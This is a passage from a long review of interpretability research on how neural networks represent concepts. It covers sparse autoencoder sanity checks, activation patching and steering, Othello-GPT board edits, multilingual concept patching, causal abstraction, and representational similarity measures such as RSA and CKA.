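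The researchers also fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its towers and cables. Without the change, it said that it was an artificial intelligence with no physical form. The feature can therefore influence what the model writes. But the feature never reaches that level in ordinary use, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model relies on it when somebody asks about San Francisco.

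### Checks on sparse autoencoders

Some features fail the kind of test that the bridge feature passed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes one that responds to "living room" in English but not to the French equivalent, so it represents an English phrase more than a kind of room. Other features had wrong labels, which a language model had written, or had no clear connection with the task they seemed to help with.

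*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applies autoencoders to transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. These autoencoders can score about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as autoencoders applied to trained transformers. This can happen because a random transformer still produces different activations for different words, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a particular word, and that feature will be easy to describe. A high score therefore doesn't show that the transformer has learned a concept.

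*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept the trained model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random versions did about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). In artificial data with known features, trained autoencoders recovered only 7–9% of the features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tested the benchmarks themselves on autoencoders with random or shuffled weights and on an artificial one that is perfect by design. A good benchmark should score the random and shuffled ones near the bottom of the scale and the perfect one near the top.

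As of 2026, a sparse autoencoder is a reasonable source of hypotheses about what a model represents, but its features should not be taken as a list of the model's concepts. These checks mostly measure average scores, so they don't refute the evidence for the bridge feature. There is no reason to expect a transformer with random weights to respond in the same way to a Greek sentence about a bridge and a photograph of that bridge.

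### Whether single neurons represent concepts

Freiesleben argues that the evidence that each neuron stands for one recognisable thing is weak. If each neuron did, researchers could study the neurons directly and wouldn't need autoencoders. He says that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing or changing it affects how the network uses the concept.

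His evidence comes mostly from image classifiers. In a method called network dissection, people mark where a concept appears in each picture, and researchers compare this region with the one where a unit is most active. The score is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. Freiesleben points out that the researchers counted a unit as a detector if it scored at least 0.04. If both regions contain 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough. The best examples scored only about 0.30. Up to 37 units in one network matched "airplane".

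In a follow-up study, removing units lowered accuracy on the affected classes by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn some human concepts, but he takes the small average drop as evidence against each concept having its own unit.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons are readable and that he and others misread the early evidence for superposition. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. The early evidence came largely from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that researchers could interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with an improved architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

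He also reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. The audits count neuron "poles", apparently because a neuron's positive and negative activity can have different meanings. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were still not understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

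Part of the difference comes from better tools and newer models, and part from what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as a neuron expanding to related text, but someone who saw only the trained neuron might call its jobs unrelated. He acknowledges that the percentages depend on such judgements and on how many weak activations are included. The retrained InceptionV1 is stronger evidence than the audits, because it shows that a change of architecture can make neurons readable without making the network larger.

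Most of the disagreement arises because Cammarata's figures measure whether individual neurons have a describable function, while Freiesleben asks whether the network depends on a single neuron for a given concept. Both can be right, because thirty-seven units could each respond to some recognisable aspect of aeroplanes, and removing one would do little harm while the others remained. Consistent with this, Cammarata found that a small network may have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. In the larger network, a general concept of a car might be spread across all of these neurons or might not exist. To find out, a researcher would have to change the neurons, individually and together, and see which cars the network could no longer recognise.

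## Causal interventions: changing a concept and watching the output

Probes can't show whether a network uses the information they find. To test that, researchers change the activations while the network runs, usually by activation patching or steering, and check whether the output changes as expected if the network uses the concept.

### How patching and steering work

Suppose a prompt asks a language model to name things from their descriptions and ends with "Earth's natural satellite ⇒". In this clean run, the model gives "moon" a probability of, say, 0.8. In an altered run, the prompt ends with a different description, and the probability of "moon" falls to 0.05. The experimenter then repeats the altered run but copies in the clean run's activations at one layer and position, and the probability of "moon" rises to 0.4.

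Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, measure the recovery as

recovery = (log p(patched) − log p(altered)) / (log p(clean) − log p(altered))

In the example, the recovery is 0.75. Experimenters can repeat this at every layer to find out where the information matters. But the patch copies everything at that point in the model, and much of it may have nothing to do with moons. Many experimenters therefore copy only a subspace, the part of the activations that lies along a few chosen directions.

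Steering needs a vector for the concept. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, computed theirs from 100 pairs of images, one with the concept (x⁺) and one without it (x⁻):

v = average of [h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)]

h(x) is the list of activations at one layer for image x. Averaging should cancel out most of the chance differences between the images. The researchers then added the vector while the model processed another input, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. They checked whether the model mentioned the concept. At the best layer, this worked in 75% of cases for emotions and 59% for objects such as cats, averaged over six models. For visual styles and for abstract concepts such as justice, it worked in only about a quarter of cases.

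Deng and colleagues conclude that abstract concepts have no dedicated subspace. However, their image pairs for objects came from collections of edited pictures, where little changes except the object, while the pairs for abstract concepts came from a stock-photo site. The vectors for abstract concepts may therefore have been noisier, so failing to steer a model with a concept's vector is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

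### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Othello suits this kind of test because its rules determine exactly which moves should become legal after an edit to the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check whether it had memorised whole games, they trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

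A nonlinear probe could read the state of each square from the activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues edited the activations to test whether Othello-GPT used this information. For example, to turn a white disc on E6 black, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the square as black. They did this at several layers in a row because the later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original board.

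They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it predicted. The edit reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, they edited the board into a position that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorised games can't explain this second result, because no game in the training data could have contained such a position.

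Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained the linear probe that successfully labels discs as "mine" or "yours" for the player about to move. Their result showed that the network represents the board linearly, although Li and colleagues had thought the representation was nonlinear. This makes editing much simpler, because adding one vector at each layer is enough to change a square.

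| Edit | Mistakes with no edit | Mistakes after adjusting to a nonlinear probe | Mistakes after adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the owner of a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The network can also find legal moves without using its internal representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had the correct list of legal moves at an earlier layer than it had the complete board. They suggest that simpler cues may be enough when few squares are empty. Yet edits to the board representation still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 mistakes, so the network seems to use the board even when simpler cues may be enough.

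### A board computed from many local rules

A transformer can't easily follow a game of Othello the way a person does, by updating the board after every move with one rule for flipping discs. The finished board from the previous move exists only in the transformer's later layers, so the early layers can't use it when they process the next move. Updating the board one move at a time would take about as many layers as there are moves, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves.

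*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), by Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, presents evidence that the network applies many local rules. One is roughly "if somebody has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". This rule is sometimes wrong, for example when B4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers have to correct it. The researchers also found 610 neurons involved in choosing moves, each detecting disc patterns that make one particular move legal. Such neurons in three layers covered about 75% of the 1,036 relevant patterns. But switching off one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the network also uses a single compact algorithm.

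In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts the neuron's activity. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well (R² above 0.7). The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced the activity of such neurons with the trees' predictions, but it did much worse when they removed the neurons.

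They also tested individual rules. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one on a diagonal and one on a row, and switched off only the neurons for the first. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the first pattern and 0.76% of positions with the second. The neurons are therefore fairly specific to their patterns, although in most positions the network could still predict the move without them.

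The forum post *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* offers mild evidence against the local-rules account. It proposes and then disproves one very specific set of rules that neurons might use to compute which discs flip, so other rules might still fit.

If the network relies on local rules, it should make more mistakes in positions where those rules conflict or leave gaps. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability of illegal moves rises during a game, reaching 7.1% by move 58. That would fit this prediction, but the study didn't trace the errors to particular rules. It also used the activations to tell legal moves from illegal ones, but left interventions for later work.

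The network can represent the board even if its earlier layers compute it with hundreds of unreliable rules. The later layers respond correctly to boards that could never occur, so they must be using something more general than stored games.

### The same concept in several languages

The concept of a book has no exact rules like those of Othello, but translation allows a similar test because the concept should stay the same while the word changes. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B prompts containing five example translations followed by a new word. One prompt asked the model to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese, and another to translate "book" from German to Italian. They copied the activations at the end of the "book" prompt into the "lemon" prompt, one layer at a time.

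| Layer of the copied activations | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

Copying at layers 12 to 16 changed the language without changing the concept, which suggests that the model determines the output language before the concept. But this doesn't show that the concept is independent of language. The model could have a German concept of a book and a separate procedure for turning German concepts into Italian words.

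To tell these apart, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for "book" over five prompts with different pairs of languages. Suppose each one is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language:

z(book, German) = z(book) + z(German)

The average then contains the whole of z(book) plus a blend of the language parts, and the model should still be able to use it. If each language had its own concept of a book, the average would be a confusing mixture. The researchers replaced the activations for the French word for "lemon" with the average, and Llama 2 answered with the Chinese word for "book". The average worked better than activations from a single language pair. Averaging over different prompts for the same pair brought no such improvement, so the gain seems to come from combining languages.

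One of the five prompts translated from Chinese, which weakens the design because the average then included activations for the word the model was supposed to produce. This can't fully explain the result, though, since activations from the German-to-Italian prompt alone also made the model answer with the Chinese word for "book".

Dumas and colleagues found that averaging gave the same improvement in other models, including Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Aya 23 8B. They also inserted the averages into a prompt that asked for a definition. With the averages, Llama 2's definitions were slightly closer in meaning to dictionary definitions than with a word from a single language, so the averages are useful for more than translation. But all the concepts were simple, and the researchers didn't test words with no close equivalent in other languages, such as German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of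 being alone in the woods.

In a 2025 study, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Similarly, many features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while other features depended on the language. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model answered with the word for "cold" in each language.

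### When the shared concepts appear

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the translation test on 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small multilingual model. In their example, the prompt asks for the French translation of *seelik*, Estonian for "skirt". They replace the activations for *seelik* with the average activations for the concept MILL, taken from prompts that translate between other languages, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian. If the model then writes *moulin*, French for "mill", the average must contain a concept that the model can express in French.

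The full experiment covered 256 pairs of nouns and translation into English, Russian and Chinese. Körner and colleagues left both languages of the target prompt out of the average, which mostly fixes the problem in the earlier design. When the answer had to be in Mandarin, the average still included Cantonese, which is similar, so the English and Russian results are more reliable. They also required the whole word to be right, because the same first token could begin either "organ" or "organizer".

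For most pairs of languages, inserting the averaged concept produced the right word at least as often as an ordinary translation prompt, and this was already true early in training. Körner and colleagues had expected that the model might start with separate concepts for each language and merge them later. To test this, they also inserted activations from a prompt that only copied English words. Early in training, these worked best for answers in English, but the multilingual average was almost as good. For answers in Russian or Chinese, the average did at least as well as the English activations. So there was no long stage in which the model had only English concepts, though a short one could have gone unnoticed because the 26 checkpoints, spread over 4 trillion tokens, were roughly 150 billion tokens apart.

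Ordinary translation improved in the last tenth of training, especially for less common languages such as Estonian and Finnish. In that phase, the developers added texts aligned across several languages, whereas earlier aligned texts had mostly been aligned with English. Körner and colleagues think the new texts helped, but the share of high-quality text also rose from 9% to 34%, so the cause is uncertain.

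The researchers read the answers and found that some of the apparent gains from patching had little to do with better translation. French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model translated it as "avocado", which counted as wrong, but answered "attorney" after patching. Most languages have separate words for the two, so averaging across languages keeps the meaning their words share. Patching also stopped the model from copying words that exist in both languages. For example, the model had left French *tour* unchanged, but translated it correctly as "tower" after patching.

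An ordinary prompt contains only the ambiguous word, while the average draws on many languages, so the comparison favours patching. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the model translates, but they are still evidence for shared concepts, because the meaning that survives averaging is the one the languages share. On the rarest concepts, however, patching produced more errors than an ordinary prompt in translation from French and Spanish into English. Körner and colleagues found similar patterns in two larger models, but they tested only nouns, one word at a time.

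### Moving relations between prompts

Xu and colleagues tested whether a concept's relations to other concepts stay the same when the examples in a prompt change. They gave Llama 3.1 70B up to 48 examples, each pairing a description with a word, followed by a new description. With 24 examples, the model named 88% of the concepts correctly. They then looked for activation directions shared by the middle and late layers, and patched only the part of the activations along those directions.

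When the researchers corrupted the descriptions in the examples, patching this subspace at about layer 40 recovered 91% of the lost log-probability. When they corrupted the final description instead, patching recovered 98%. Deleting everything outside the subspace hardly affected the answers, except in the last few layers. Deleting the subspace itself made the answers worse, but the model could often still answer, so it must have other ways of reaching the answer.

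To move a relation between prompts, researchers took the difference between the activations for two concepts in one prompt, such as the moon and a lamp. They rotated this difference to fit a second prompt with other examples, then added it to the activations for the lamp there. This made the model much more likely to answer "moon", and it worked almost as well as using a difference from the second prompt itself. They found the rotation using other concepts. A rotation keeps all distances and angles the same, so it can't create relations that weren't there.

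The two prompts still had the same task and format, and differed only in their examples. This is a narrower kind of invariance than Opiełka and colleagues looked for when they compared open-ended questions with multiple-choice ones. The effect was also weaker in smaller models.

### Causal abstraction

All these experiments test whether a network uses a particular piece of information. Causal abstraction extends the test to a complete hypothesis about how the network computes its answer. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, matches each of its variables to part of the network's activations, and then makes the same change to a variable and its matching activations. If the algorithm describes the network well, the algorithm and the network should still give the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, proposes this approach as a theoretical foundation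 for research on the inner workings of networks.

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to work out whether "(A and B) or C" is true, where A, B and C are simple comparisons between tokens. The formula "(A or C) and (B or C)" always gives the same answer, so no test of the answers alone could show which formula the network follows.

An intervention can distinguish between two ways a network might compute "(A and B) or C". Take a base input in which A, B and C are all false, and a source input in which A and B are true and C is false. If the network computes "A and B" as a separate step, copying the result of that step from the source run into the base run makes the final answer true. If it computes "A or C" and "B or C" instead, copying either result alone leaves the final answer false, because the other is still false.

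Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the same swap. A variable may not correspond to particular neurons, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of the activations and swaps only a few of the rotated dimensions. It adjusts the rotation so that the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's as closely as possible.

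Scores between chance and 100% are hard to interpret. In the logic task, DAS found a place in the network that seemed to hold the final answer, but its accuracy was only about 78%. Li and colleagues then grouped the inputs by whether swaps between them worked. In one group, "A and B" was always false, so the final answer was simply C. That place in the network was representing C, which had looked like the final answer whenever the two were the same. By repeating the procedure, they found that the network computes "A and B" as a separate step.

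They applied the same method to facts about cities in Llama 3.1 8B. A variant of DAS had found a subspace for the language people speak in a city, but its accuracy was only 14%. Swaps worked about 98% of the time between two English-speaking cities or two Spanish-speaking cities, but mostly failed between cities with different languages. The 98% is weak evidence, because a swap between cities that share a language shouldn't change the answer, so a swap that did nothing would also pass. So this subspace doesn't represent language as a general property of cities.

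### When a successful swap is misleading

A swap can also produce the predicted output for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described one way this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). Suppose a network has two activations. The first is 1 when a statement is true and −1 when it is false, but it has no effect on the later layers. The second is always 0 in normal use, but setting it to 1 would make the network output "true". Patching either one alone does nothing, because the first has no effect and patching the second only replaces 0 with 0.

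Now suppose the experimenter patches along the diagonal between the two axes. The false statement has activations (−1, 0) and the true one (1, 0). Replacing only the false statement's component along the diagonal with the true statement's turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1), and the network answers "true". This happens because the patch activates a dormant pathway that the network never uses for this purpose, so the diagonal only seems to represent truth.

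DAS is vulnerable to this problem because it searches for whichever directions produce the desired output. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov's definition of an illusion is too broad because it can include even intuitive and desirable explanations. They also argued that the cases Makelov's team found in practice came from how it trained and tested the subspaces. One check is to remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore and patch the rest. In the example, this removes the effect, whereas a direction the network really uses should keep much of its effect.

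The Othello result is less likely to depend on dormant pathways, because Nanda and colleagues took their directions from a probe trained only to read the board, not to change the predicted moves. It would be a strange coincidence if directions found this way switched on dormant pathways that led to the right legal moves on a thousand different boards.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Causal abstraction needs a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, but its definition doesn't require that map to be linear. They prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be matched to any algorithm under reasonable assumptions. A perfect match would then show nothing about the network, because the map itself could be performing the algorithm's computation. Large probes have a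 similar problem, because they can learn random labels for words.

Allowing only linear maps avoids this result but assumes that networks represent variables linearly, and some might not. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because, without the restriction, researchers have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in the map for a given gain in accuracy. The result also makes the linear code for the Othello board more valuable as evidence, because adding a fixed vector lets the map do little of the computing itself.

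Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, use only linear maps for this reason. They also point out that interchange intervention accuracy uses only the algorithm's output after a swap. A researcher can therefore list the possible answers and state which one a swap should produce, without writing an algorithm.

One example is a multiple-choice question about the colour of coconuts, with options labelled X, C, P and A. "Brown" is second, so the answer is C. The source prompt is a different question with options labelled K, B, Q and D, and its answer is the fourth option, D. If a subspace holds the position of the correct option, swapping in its value from the source prompt should change the coconut answer to A. If the subspace holds the letter instead, the answer should change to D.

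On a standard benchmark, their method located variables about as well as DAS did with labelled examples. It takes its target answers from the model's behaviour, so it can also follow the model's mistakes. On science questions, their subspace tracked the model's answers, including the wrong ones, better than a subspace trained on the correct answers did. They also trained a version to produce answers the researcher chose, without a source prompt, and it succeeded on 94.8% of new requests. This success rate measures control over the answer, however, and Muratore and Mathis note that the directions that best change a concept can differ from those that best read it.

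## Representational similarity, and its disagreement with causal tests

Patching and steering test whether a model uses some information. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests for invariance by checking which inputs the model represents similarly.

### From brain scans to attention heads

*Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) introduced RSA to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computer models to one another. A brain scan gives a number for each small block of tissue and a model gives one for each artificial neuron, but there is no obvious way to pair blocks with neurons. RSA avoids the need to pair them by measuring, within each system separately, how much the responses to every pair of stimuli differ. The MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, describes a common measure of this difference, which is 1 minus the correlation between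 the two responses. It is 0 for perfectly correlated responses, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for opposite ones.

The results form a table with a row and a column for each stimulus. If a monkey, a person and a network all receive the same stimuli, their tables are the same size, and the researcher can correlate them. *Representational maps in the brain* describes an early application of this method. Neuroscientists compared people's and monkeys' responses to pictures of animate and inanimate objects, even though they had scanned the people and recorded from single cells in the monkeys.

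One of the tables can also come from a hypothesis. Suppose a model receives an antonym question and a synonym question, each in an open-ended and a multiple-choice format. These four prompts form six pairs. If a component of the model represents the relation regardless of format, its representations should be most similar within the two pairs that share a relation. The table gives invented similarities for two components.

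| Pair of prompts | Hypothesis | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open, antonym multiple-choice | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Synonym open, synonym multiple-choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Antonym open, synonym open | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, synonym multiple-choice | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Antonym open, synonym multiple-choice | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, synonym open | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
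| **RSA score** | | **0.83** | **0** |

The score here is Spearman's correlation, which uses only the ranks. The average rank of six pairs is 3.5. Component A's ranks differ from that by 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5. In the hypothesis, the tied pairs share their ranks, so the differences are 2, 2, −1, −1, −1 and −1. Multiplying the two lists term by term and adding up gives 12, and the score is

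12 / √(17.5 × 12) ≈ 0.83

where 17.5 and 12 are the sums of the squared differences in each list. Component A does everything the hypothesis predicts, so 0.83 is the maximum. It can't reach 1 because the hypothesis doesn't rank the two same-relation pairs against each other, while the component's similarities do.

Component B scores 0 because it mainly groups the prompts by format. But it still carries some information about the relation, since prompts that share only a relation are more alike (0.4 and 0.3) than prompts that share nothing (0.2 and 0.1). A low RSA score therefore means that a concept doesn't dominate a component's similarities, though the component may still carry information about it.

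Researchers who compare two networks often use a related measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). As *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains, both networks must receive the same number of inputs, but they can have different numbers of activations. With the activations in tables X and Y, one row per input, and each column's average subtracted, the linear version is

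CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is the same as computing the dot product of every pair of inputs in each network and taking the cosine similarity of the two resulting tables. It is 1 if the tables match up to a change of scale.

### Whether different models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as models improve, their representations become more alike, even when one is trained on pictures and another on text, because they all approach the same statistical model of the world. To test this, researchers give a vision model a set of pictures and a language model the captions, then check whether pictures that the vision model represents similarly have captions that the language model represents similarly. Since one model receives only pixels and the other only words,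 a match would suggest that both represent something about the things in the pictures.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger models can look more alike than they are. The first is width, because even two sets of activations that are unrelated noise have a CKA above zero, and it rises as the number of activations grows relative to the number of inputs. The second is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 30-layer models give 900 comparisons, while two 10-layer models give 100, so the best match between the deeper models will tend to be higher by chance.

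Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, repeat the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers, and find the score that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceed. The calibrated score is

(observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. If the observed CKA is 0.6 and shuffled captions can easily give 0.5, for example, the calibrated score is only 0.2.

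Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. They also counted how many of each picture's ten nearest neighbours matched those of its caption. About 1% would match by chance, regardless of the models' width. This measure's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85, but the models did not agree on how far apart the neighbours were. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which things are near each other.

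Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, which would leave convergence on the overall arrangement an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that, besides differing in scale, CKA depends on the sizes of the similarities, while a list of neighbours ignores them. The contrast between the two measures may therefore have as much to do with order and distance as with local and global structure.

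Even solid evidence that models place the same items close together would not show what their representations are about. Two models might place dogs near wolves because both models represent something like "canine", or because grass tends to appear in photographs and captions of both animals. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly objects that, without a criterion for what a representation is about, the Platonic hypothesis risks treating a spurious correlation as a shared representation of reality.

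### Comparing models with people

Researchers can use the odd-one-out task to make a table of how similar people find different objects. A person gets three objects and picks the one that fits least. The similarity of two objects is how often neither is picked when both appear. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave this task to GPT-3.5, which read descriptions of the objects, and to Gemini Pro Vision, which received photographs. The 1,854 objects make about 1.06 billion possible triplets, of which the researchers used 4.7 million that people had already judged.

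They then fitted 66 dimensions, such as "animal-related" or "food-related", to each set of choices, so that an object's values on these dimensions predicted the choices. For GPT-3.5, 31 of the 66 dimensions correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, and for Gemini, 42 did. This threshold is lenient, because a correlation of 0.4 means that two dimensions share only 16% of their variance. People also relied more on colour, shape and texture than the models did. In one triplet, the most relevant dimension was "red" for people and "protective" for the language model. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar limit across about 4,442 concepts, with models resembling people less on features that involve the senses or movement.

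These similarities come from a model's answers, and similarities computed from its activations can differ. Du, Fu and colleagues checked this in two open models by building a second table from activations. It correlated with the table from the model's choices at 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL's choices also matched people's much better than its activations did (0.70 against 0.42), so human-like choices are weak evidence of human-like internal states.

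The result also depends on the task used to measure a model's similarities. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) reported that similarities from a language model's lists of features accounted for 78% of the variance in people's odd-one-out judgements, while its direct ratings of pairs accounted for 14%. The models tested are old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the problem could affect any study that uses a single task.

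Two systems can also have a moderately high RSA score while using different strategies. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared people with VGG-16, an image classifier, and found a correlation of 0.55 between their similarity tables. When they fitted dimensions to both, the human dimensions mostly concerned what objects are, while many of the network's concerned how objects look. One of the network's dimensions seemed to represent animals, but some animals scored low on it, and cages and mesh scored high. People and the network often chose the same odd one out based on different dimensions.

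### Similarity without a shared concept

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple case in which two systems get a high RSA score although they work differently. They placed objects on a plane according to two features. One system bases its similarities on the distance between two objects, and the other on the angle between them as seen from the origin. In a set of birds and bicycles, pairs that were farther apart also tended to have larger angles between them, so the two similarity tables were highly correlated. In a set of dogs and aeroplanes, distance and angle did not match in this way, and the correlation was low. This could happen if, for example, dogs and aeroplanes lay in the same direction but at different distances.

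The two systems had not changed, so the score depended on the choice of objects. The choice of photographs can affect the score in the same way. If every animal in a dataset has fur and every vehicle has straight edges, a network that responds to texture will group the pictures in the same way as a person who thinks about animals. In a later paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, the same researchers argue that current datasets probably contain such confounds, and that experimenters need to alter the images to remove them.

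In language models, much of the similarity may come from the architecture and the prompt. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. It split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Models that gave different answers to a problem were more alike (0.951) than models that gave the same answer (0.906).

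In their most telling comparison, models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained models. A random network has learned no concepts, so its similarity to another random network has to come from the inputs, the architecture or the measure. The measure may well contribute, because width inflates CKA when there are more activations than inputs, and these models have thousands of activations but were compared on only 800 problems. But width can't explain the drop after the decision point, since a model's layers are all equally wide.

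A low score can also mislead. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes small networks that each learned two features. Some had to compute whether a sum was odd or even, which is hard to learn, while others computed only simple linear features. Two networks that both did the hard computation scored as less similar to each other than to a network that did only the simple one. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. In a network of several linear layers, many settings of the weights produce the same outputs, and their similarity tables can differ widely. RSA tracks what such networks compute only if something, such as a constraint on the weights, forces them all to have the same table.

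### Function vectors

Experimenters can control these problems more easily by designing inputs in which a concept and a surface feature vary independently. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson did this for relations such as "antonym", in response to an influential claim about how language models represent a task.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for where a model represents the task when its prompt contains only examples, such as pairs of opposites. They scored each attention head by activation patching, using corrupted prompts in which the answers were shuffled. In GPT-J, they took the ten highest-scoring heads out of 448, averaged each head's output over many antonym prompts, and added the ten averages to get the function vector for antonyms.

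They then added this vector to the activations at one layer while the model processed a prompt without examples, which gave it no way to tell what the task was. Across six tasks, including antonyms, plurals and capital cities, the vectors raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed *The word "x", means* with the opposite of x 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it. All these tests used only words that the model got right when given ten examples, so they measure how well a vector can trigger a skill the model already has.

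The vectors had an effect in the early and middle layers but lost it in the late ones. Todd and colleagues concluded that a function vector triggers later computations and doesn't itself contain the answer. They also tried 20 other prompt layouts, with different labels and punctuation around the words, and the vectors still helped. Many researchers came to treat a function vector as the model's representation of the underlying concept.

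### Two sets of attention heads

Opiełka and colleagues tested that claim with more varied formats. Their seven relations were antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. They used 50 prompts for each relation in each of three formats, or 1,050 in total. The open-ended prompts contained five examples and asked for a word, while the multiple-choice prompts contained three examples and asked for the letter of one of four options. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B.

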